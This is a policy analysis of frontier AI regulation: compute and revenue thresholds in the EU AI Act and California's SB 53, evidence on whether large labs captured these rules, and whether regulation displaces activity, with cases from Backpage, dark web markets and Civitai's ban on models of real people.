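In the first row, stopping below the threshold saves the developer about $10 million in computing, and the loss in quality is smaller than the 2% that Pistillo and Villalobos thought would stand out from random variation. Even light regulation would make stopping worthwhile. A lab that plans to use ten times the threshold would have to give up its place at the frontier to stay under it, so any clustering is more likely among developers a step behind the leading labs.

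A developer could also keep a model's ability while moving compute elsewhere, by letting the model work longer on each answer or by distilling a stronger model. It could also underreport its compute. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.6 × 10^24 and stay within the permitted error. But the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it is comparably capable, so a developer gains less by stopping just short of it.

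If enough developers avoided the US laws by building on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, labs that release open weights would have a commercial reason to train models just under that threshold.

### Who is near the AI lines

Clustering below the AI thresholds would be hard for outsiders to detect. The laws are new, and few models are close to the thresholds. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) also notes that developers of most well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold and below the American one. Such estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a model trained with 95% of the threshold compute from one that passed the threshold.

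The number of models above the compute thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI had found 24 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The growth rates in that paper's median forecast imply about 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26. These projections date from April 2025, but they suggest that the EU's threshold already affects many developers outside the few leading labs.

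Far fewer companies are likely to be near California's $500 million revenue threshold, because training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million, and few companies of that size can spend a fifth of their revenue on one model. More companies would be near the threshold if courts counted the original lab's compute in a fine-tuner's total.

The EU's AI Office can look for clustering just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold more easily than outsiders can, because providers must give it their training compute on request. It could compare some of the reported totals with data centre records, as Askenazy and colleagues compared tax returns with payrolls. It would miss many open-weight models, because their developers are exempt from the documentation duty below the threshold.

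Lawmakers can also make a threshold less abrupt by phasing duties in. Since 2012, all but the largest newly listed US companies have had up to five years before the auditor's check applies. A 2019 French law made some duties, including profit-sharing, depend on exceeding the threshold for five years in a row. Five years is a long time in AI, and a delay would leave a dangerous model unregulated when it is newest. A short delay would suit the revenue test better than the compute test, because growing sales do not make a company's model more dangerous.

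## Whether large labs have shaped the rules in their favour

Large labs and their trade associations have tried to influence frontier AI laws, and in the best-documented cases they mostly asked for weaker rules. Critics suspect that large labs helped write rules that they can easily afford and smaller rivals cannot, but the evidence does not show that any enacted AI law burdens smaller rivals by design.

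### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

Economists have long suspected that industries shape regulation in their favour. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Rules that keep new firms out are worth more to an industry than cash subsidies, which attract new firms that want a share, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such rules. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

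Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. He expected small firms to win such favours, so an exemption for small AI developers does not refute his theory.

A critic in ProMarket thinks the words "as a rule" claim too much. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the method. Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from who gained by it, but every regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture only if it includes:

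- an account of the public interest that others could challenge and disprove;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways captured their regulator. A lab's letter in support of an AI bill should be read with the same caution.

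Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation or a completely new regime would, from weak capture, which reduces a law's benefits without eliminating them. Proof that labs had weakened a law would therefore not be enough to justify repealing it.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could measure an agency's decisions against the statutes it enforces, but that does not show whether companies shaped the statute itself in their favour. For California's SB 53, the report of the governor's working group can serve as a rough benchmark instead, because the bill's author set out to implement its recommendations.

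### What policy experts described

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, four of the interviews were with Europeans, and none of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They most often named these channels of influence:

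| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Rely on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
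| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed whether AI policy was being used to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was. One said that AI developers did not yet have enough of a business to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with "billion-dollar training runs".

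A former congressional staffer, whose explanation was closer to the critics' suspicion, thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

Four experts named donations and gifts, including campaign contributions, as an important channel of influence, and a fifth expected them to become one. One expert pointed to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Many elected officials reportedly understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A venture capital firm profits when young companies grow, so this is weak evidence of a campaign by established labs against newcomers. If such spending defeats a frontier law, large labs save the most in compliance costs, because small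 developers are mostly exempt.

Interviews like these can show how companies seek influence but cannot prove capture. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they showed each one a list of possible channels of influence, which may have shaped the answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether policy had moved away from the public interest. Most did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

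*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in news articles about major AI events. It found 27 established patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is good evidence of what companies attempted in public, but weaker evidence that they changed a law, and it probably misses much of what happens in private meetings.

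*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI rules might be especially vulnerable to industry influence. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from the companies they want to regulate. California's legislators could also draw on a working group whose three leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, but they did not always follow its advice.

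### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Industry had far more access to EU officials than anyone else. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies and their representatives accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023. Interviewees described several requests from companies, which would have affected small developers in quite different ways.

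Some companies wanted lawmakers to shift duties from the makers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy those models. This would have benefited labs and burdened their customers. A start-up that built a product on a lab's model would have been responsible for a system it could not fully inspect.

This effort mostly failed. The final Act gives model providers duties of their own, including a duty to inform the firms that build on their models. Labs did keep one advantage in the rules for high-risk systems. A sentence in their terms of use can free them from having to help a customer who turns their system into, say, a hiring tool. The interviews contain no evidence that labs were responsible for this rule.

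Companies also sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher compute threshold for the most advanced ones. Both requests would help smaller model developers at least as much as the leading labs. A higher threshold can exempt a competitor whose models fall just below it, but it doesn't help a lab whose models are far above it. The open-source exemption in the final Act helps anyone who releases a smaller model freely, though it also means they don't have to give information to developers who build on it.

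Young companies can also shape rules in their own favour. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, one of the best-known lobbyists. A former senior French official, he co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. When such lobbying succeeds, it may harm the public even if it increases competition.

### Industry's objections to California's bills

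Under SB 1047, which was vetoed, a large lab could have owed up to 10% of what it spent on compute to train a model if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $100 million of compute to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that small companies can also build dangerous models. They repeated the objection in a 2025 letter about SB 53. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter in *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

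The associations' warning about size tests is the closest thing in the California record to an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The legislature kept the revenue test, but if it had simply dropped it, every company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have needed a full safety framework. However, the working group had given the same warning, and the associations may have used it mainly to argue that the bill was badly designed. They also asked for several changes that would have made compliance easier for everyone covered, such as 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

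The associations also asked for a clear statement that a lab's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model. This would have helped labs most, but it might also have helped small developers, because labs have less reason to prohibit changes they aren't responsible for. The public would have borne the risk if nobody else became responsible for the modified model.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies and said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition might lead labs to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

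That letter is consistent with the former staffer's theory, because a lab gains when the law makes its competitors match what it already spends, but it is equally consistent with a sincere concern about safety. The competitors named in the letter as having adopted similar practices were Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, none of which is small. Stigler described regulation as something an industry acquires, which fits SB 53 poorly because three advocacy groups sponsored the bill.

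### How SB 53's revenue line rose to $500 million

SB 53 at first had no revenue test. The version of 8 July 2025 covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in an earlier analysis of the bill for 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in yearly revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. They noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and made many other changes.

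| | Bill on 8 July | With the July committee amendments | With the September amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue line | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Duties below the line | Not applicable | None | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who may update the definitions | The attorney general | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

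Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the staff did not record who had asked for each change. The trade associations' September letter does not explain the higher revenue threshold, because in it they objected to using any size test.

The higher threshold helped mid-sized companies. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have faced the heaviest duties under the July amendments, but only the basic ones under the September version. The largest labs gained nothing directly, because their revenue was far above either figure. The lower threshold would have served them better if they had wanted to use the law against their closest challengers.

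The smallest companies may have ended up slightly worse off. After the July amendments, the bill's frontier rules put no duties on a developer with less than $100 million in revenue, whatever it trained. The September version gave basic duties to every frontier developer. A three-person firm that fine-tuned a very large model would have had no such duties in July, but under the final law that depends on whether the original lab's compute counts as the firm's. The change does not look intended to burden such firms, because the September version also included the words "the person has used", which are their best argument for being exempt.

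The large labs' real gains were the removal of audits and the cut in the maximum fine. If the working group's report is the benchmark, dropping the audits comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the group had called independent assessment essential and staff linked the change to the bill's opponents.

Even in this case, the evidence does not fully prove capture. The working group had also recorded doubts about whether there were enough qualified auditors, so a legislator could have dropped the audit requirement for that reason. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly", and this was one set of amendments to one bill. If it was capture, it was probably the weak kind, because California still ended up with new disclosure duties. The opponents' success did not extend to Illinois, whose law requires audits from 2028.

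### Evidence in public comments

US federal agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule, and many have done so for AI. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check, a tactic scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

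Businesses gave fewer citations than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Companies may therefore leave the detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them.

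Tran and colleagues also counted how often organisations cited their own work and found that businesses did not stand out. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

The researchers conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. This is a useful correction, but it covers only one channel of influence. They did not measure whether comments changed any rule, and a company that can meet officials in private has less need to submit a heavily footnoted public comment. Earlier research they cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final federal rules. The researchers also excluded comments shorter than two pages, and state laws such as SB 53 do not go through this federal process.

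### Weaker rules or barriers to rivals

A lab can lobby for weak rules and also use rules against rivals. It might oppose regulation for as long as it can, then support a law that requires what it already does. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case in the textile industry, where large firms stopped seeking changes to a US limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. One economist concluded that the firms valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that it might have survived because Congress rarely changes laws, or because the public supported it.

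SB 53's compliance costs are unlikely to be a barrier for companies that train frontier models. A compliance programme of $1 million a year would add only about 1% to the cost of a single training run above the threshold.

The argument is stronger for derivative developers, who may spend less on training than on a legal opinion. A rule that counted the original lab's compute against every fine-tuner could discourage small firms from using the most capable open-weight models, which compete with the products that closed labs sell. SB 53 might have this effect on one reading, but the committee analyses don't show any lab asking for that reading.

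Ball argues that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors and have more often used existing regulations. He worries at least as much that other groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, health care companies and universities, could press a central AI regulator to protect their business. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to give legal advice might have more to fear from lawyers than from the lab whose model it uses.

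California will soon produce better evidence. Its Department of Technology must consult industry, academics and the open-source community before it makes its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027. If a lab with only closed models asks the department to count the compute used to train an original model towards a fine-tuner's total, and the legislature agrees without a good safety reason, the critics will have a much stronger case.

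## Whether rules push activity out of regulators' sight

People covered by a rule can continue the same activity where the regulator isn't looking, which criminologists call displacement. In AI, a developer who builds on someone else's model can move their version to another host or share it privately. A company can move to another country, or keep a product out of a country whose rules it dislikes. A developer can also switch to a method that doesn't count toward a regulatory threshold, such as distillation or using more compute for each answer.

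Most of the good evidence comes from illegal online markets. Trade usually recovered within days or months after a large site closed, but the markets lost many occasional users and sometimes became harder to investigate. The best-documented AI case, Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people, shared some of these features. The evidence that AI laws have pushed developers abroad is much weaker.

### Telling displacement from a fall in activity

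A simple ratio separates the two:

displacement rate = increase elsewhere caused by the closure ÷ activity lost at the closed site

Suppose a site with 1,000 advertisements closes, causing 700 more to appear on other sites. The displacement rate is 70%, and the remaining 30% is a real fall. To calculate the rate, researchers need counts from before the closure, counts from every site people might move to, and an estimate of what would have happened without the closure. They can seldom count activity in private channels, so some of the fall they measure may be activity that has moved there.

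Early counts can also mislead. In April 2018 US authorities seized Backpage, the country's largest site for sex advertising. *The Backpage.com Bust*, by the Helsinki Commission, a US government body, called the immediate drop in advertising one of the seizure's biggest victories, citing a fall from about 2.75 million advertisements in March to 1 million in April. By late November advertising had rebounded, according to the Associated Press's *Online sex ads rebound, months after shutdown of Backpage* (2018).

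### Sex advertising after FOSTA

Congress had passed FOSTA two weeks before the seizure. The law removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, and made it a crime to run a site intending to promote prostitution. Craigslist closed its US personals section, the other main place for such advertisements, two days after the vote.

In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) measured displacement by comparing 153 cities, some of which had relied on these two sites much more than others. After the closures, advertising on other sites grew most in the cities that had lost the most. By the seventh month, each lost advertisement had led to 0.73 new ones on other sites, and the number was still rising. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States.

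Zeng and colleagues found no measurable effect on reported sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, rapes or murders of women. Supporters of the law had expected less trafficking, and opponents had warned that women pushed back onto the street would face more violence. The data support neither prediction, although the trafficking figures are poor. Fewer than 73% of advertisers may have moved, because the estimate is based on advertisements, and someone who used to advertise on one site may now use three.

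The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that many operators had moved their sites overseas, mainly to Europe, and that no single site had replaced Backpage nationally. In a 2019 document, the FBI said its ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers had decreased significantly. Agents had known Backpage well, and the company generally answered legal requests for information. Operators abroad may ignore such requests, and a formal request through another government can take months or years.

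A Senate investigation had found that Backpage knowingly carried advertisements for trafficking victims. The site was a major source of both harm and evidence, and closing it removed the evidence more reliably than it removed the harm.

FOSTA became law five days after the seizure, so GAO could not separate their effects. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's most serious new offence, relying mostly on older racketeering and money laundering laws. If FOSTA contributed to the move abroad, it did so mainly through the threat of prosecution.

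### When closures reduced the total

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin records to follow individual users from one illegal market to another after 24 unexpected closures, some by police and some by operators who ran off with their customers' money. Total trade recovered in nine days on average. Five days after a closure, the number of users active on another market was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the closed one. Users who moved had typically traded about ten times as much as those who stopped.

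Police had somewhat more success against DDoS-for-hire services, which customers pay to flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 they seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most.

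| Intervention | Effect on total activity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of two leading US sex-advertising sites, 2018 | 73% of lost advertisements replaced by month seven | Zeng and colleagues |
| 24 closures of illegal markets, 2011–2019 | Trade recovered in nine days on average | ElBahrawy and colleagues |
| Seizure of 49 DDoS-for-hire addresses, December 2022 | Attacks fell 20–40% for up to about six weeks | Vu and colleagues |
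| Seizure of 13 more, May 2023 | Little effect | Vu and colleagues |
| Search adverts warning UK users, December 2017–June 2018 | UK attacks stopped growing while attacks elsewhere rose | Vu and colleagues, from earlier research |

The search adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and warned people looking for these services that attacks are illegal. Demand returned soon after the adverts stopped. The warnings may have worked because many customers were young and did not realise they were breaking the law. The same is probably true of some people who make fake nudes of classmates.

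Acting against many suppliers at once has also reduced illegal activity overall. Research reviewed by Zeng and colleagues found that closing one or two large piracy sites mostly sent people to other sites, but disrupting enough of them led some people to pay for films and music instead. One study of online drug sales found that action against several sellers reduced illegal trade without a matching rise on other sites.

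Payment firms can do some of this without a court order. When PayPal closed accounts linked to DDoS-for-hire services in 2017, the services' revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. Closing a meeting place can have a worse side effect. Vu and colleagues describe a more dispersed market after the largest hacking forum shut its section for these services in 2016, with sellers scattered across private chat channels and no central site.

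### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Payment firms also prompted the largest known removal of AI models. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor* reports that Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 under pressure from payment firms but still lost its card processor, with payments due to stop on 23 May. The same week, the site banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai attributed the ban partly to new AI regulations in the US and Europe. Law therefore contributed, but payment firms had more immediate power over the company.

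The ban covered a large category. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 Civitai models and other files it surveyed, or 15%, were adapters for depicting a real person. Hawkins and colleagues published a similar count, nearly 35,000, shortly before the ban.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users copied them during that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the adapters in the earlier survey, and it includes only one organised effort on one host. People who had already downloaded a model could also keep using it.

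Other uploaders moved to a rival, Tensor.Art. In July it also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A single government would have had trouble reaching both sites so quickly. But Tensor.Art called its restrictions temporary, and payment firms do not have to explain their decisions or hear appeals from people whose lawful models are removed.

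In a later count covering eight sites up to May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that hosts prohibit or restrict. Only 935 of them were for depicting real people. That is 97% fewer than the nearly 35,000 counted before the ban, but the two counts used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's own "Celebrity" tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords taken from hosts' rules and kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised a restricted purpose. Uploaders have good reason to avoid those words after a ban, so 935 is a minimum.

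Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that were still available elsewhere after Civitai removed them. This figure is not limited to models of real people, and without the total number of removals, we can't tell what share of removed models remained available. Much of the copying happened on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change and a month before its ban on models of real people. The number of new restricted-purpose models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The first rule change therefore seems to have prompted people to make copies without discouraging new uploads.

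The copies are harder to monitor than the originals were. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 repositories, 80% of which had no model card or an empty one. A host that relies on user reports is unlikely to hear about a file nobody can recognise. But 424 accounts uploaded all of these files between them, so the archive depends on fairly few people.

None of this shows how much use of such models fell. The number of files is a poor measure of displacement because one surviving copy of a model can serve any number of people, whereas a lost advertisement attracts no customers until it is replaced. Downloads across all hosts would be a better measure, but they would still leave out private sharing.

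Civitai's ban on models of real people could help new victims more than celebrities whose models people had already copied. The site had let users offer rewards for custom models, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these requests were for adapters, which a buyer can reuse and share. The ban removes a convenient way to pay a stranger for a model of a real person. Someone with the right skills can still make one at home in minutes, so the ban probably deters casual users much more than determined ones.

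### Products withheld from the EU

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products. Most of the features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. The case is often cited as evidence that regulation deprives Europeans of AI, but it had little to do with the AI Act.

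In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The models, which handle images as well as text, appeared in September under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there. Meta was then in a dispute with European privacy regulators over training on its users' posts.

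The AI Act is an unlikely explanation because Meta went on offering text-only models in Europe, including the largest Llama 3.1, whose training compute was well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. If Meta had wanted to avoid the Act's heaviest duties, it would have had most reason to withhold that model. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation when they are lobbying to change it, so their stated reasons need to be checked against what they do.

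Withholding a model from the EU can still shift the burden to smaller firms. If a start-up used such a model in a product it sold in the EU, it would break the licence and, under the European Commission's guidelines, take on the provider's duties that the original lab had avoided. To enforce those duties, the regulator would have to find the start-up, which is harder than finding a large company such as Meta.

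### Why developers choose Chinese open-weight models

Many developers who build on other companies' models now use Chinese ones, including Thomson Reuters and Airbnb, which both use Qwen. AI laws didn't drive this choice, because they don't treat Chinese models more leniently. California's compute threshold is the same wherever the original model comes from, and the EU's rules cover providers outside Europe.

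Price and quality explain the choice better. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was very good, fast and cheap. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026 trailed the closed frontier by about half as much as the best American open-weight model did.

Regulation could indirectly push activity out of regulators' sight if it discouraged American labs from releasing weights. OpenAI and Amazon have both released capable open-weight models since 2025, so regulation has not stopped such releases entirely, but it may have prevented some. A better test would compare the models developers chose before and after January 2026, in states with and without frontier laws.

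Whatever the reason, the shift leaves regulators with less information. British and American officials could test Kimi K3 because its weights were public, but they cannot easily make a Chinese lab explain how it trained a model. An open-weight developer below the EU's systemic-risk threshold does not need a representative in Europe.

### Which rules are most exposed

Bans on categories of model files are the rules most likely to push activity out of regulators' sight, because copying a file takes almost no effort and the copy works as well as the original. Rules that require official approval before a public launch, like China's filing procedure, can also do so, since a developer can offer the model privately instead.

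Labs are less able to avoid compute thresholds by moving abroad, because a lab that leaves California or the EU must still follow their rules to sell there. It can more easily stay below a threshold by changing how it builds a model, for example by distilling a larger one. But developers do this anyway to save money, so a rise in small, capable models would be weak evidence of avoidance. A cluster of models just below a threshold would be stronger evidence, but it would be visible only if developers published their training compute.

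Rules on uses such as hiring are the hardest to escape by moving, because an employer in Paris has to recruit in Paris wherever its software comes from. The employer can still use a tool without telling anyone, so enforcing these rules depends on complaints and inspections.

Whether rules push activity out of regulators' sight depends as much on who has the duty as on the type of rule. A travel company with offices, customers and a bank account would gain little by hiding its booking assistant, but a hobbyist can upload the same weights under a new name within an hour. If a law placed heavy duties on every fine-tuner, regulators would therefore first lose sight of the people they knew least about, while established firms would remain visible and bear the compliance costs.

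### What a regulator loses when a host closes a category

When Civitai allowed models of real people, anyone could see how many there were, how often people downloaded them and which accounts had uploaded them. This made Hawkins and colleagues' count possible. A regulator who wants the same figures today would have to search many sites for files without names or descriptions.

The people shown in the models may also find it harder to have them removed. A woman who found a model of herself on Civitai could ask one company to take it down. She may now have to find each copy and write to several hosts, some of them in countries where she has no legal claim. But far fewer people are likely to come across the model by chance, and for many victims that will matter more than whether researchers can count such models.

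A host can reduce the loss by planning the closure. Civitai announced its ban before it removed the models, which gave users time to copy them. Blocking downloads on the day of the announcement would be safer, while keeping the files' fingerprints, download counts and uploader records for investigators. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share identifiers of the models they remove so that others can recognise exact copies. Slightly altered copies would escape this check, so hosts should also look for the few hundred accounts that do most of the archiving.
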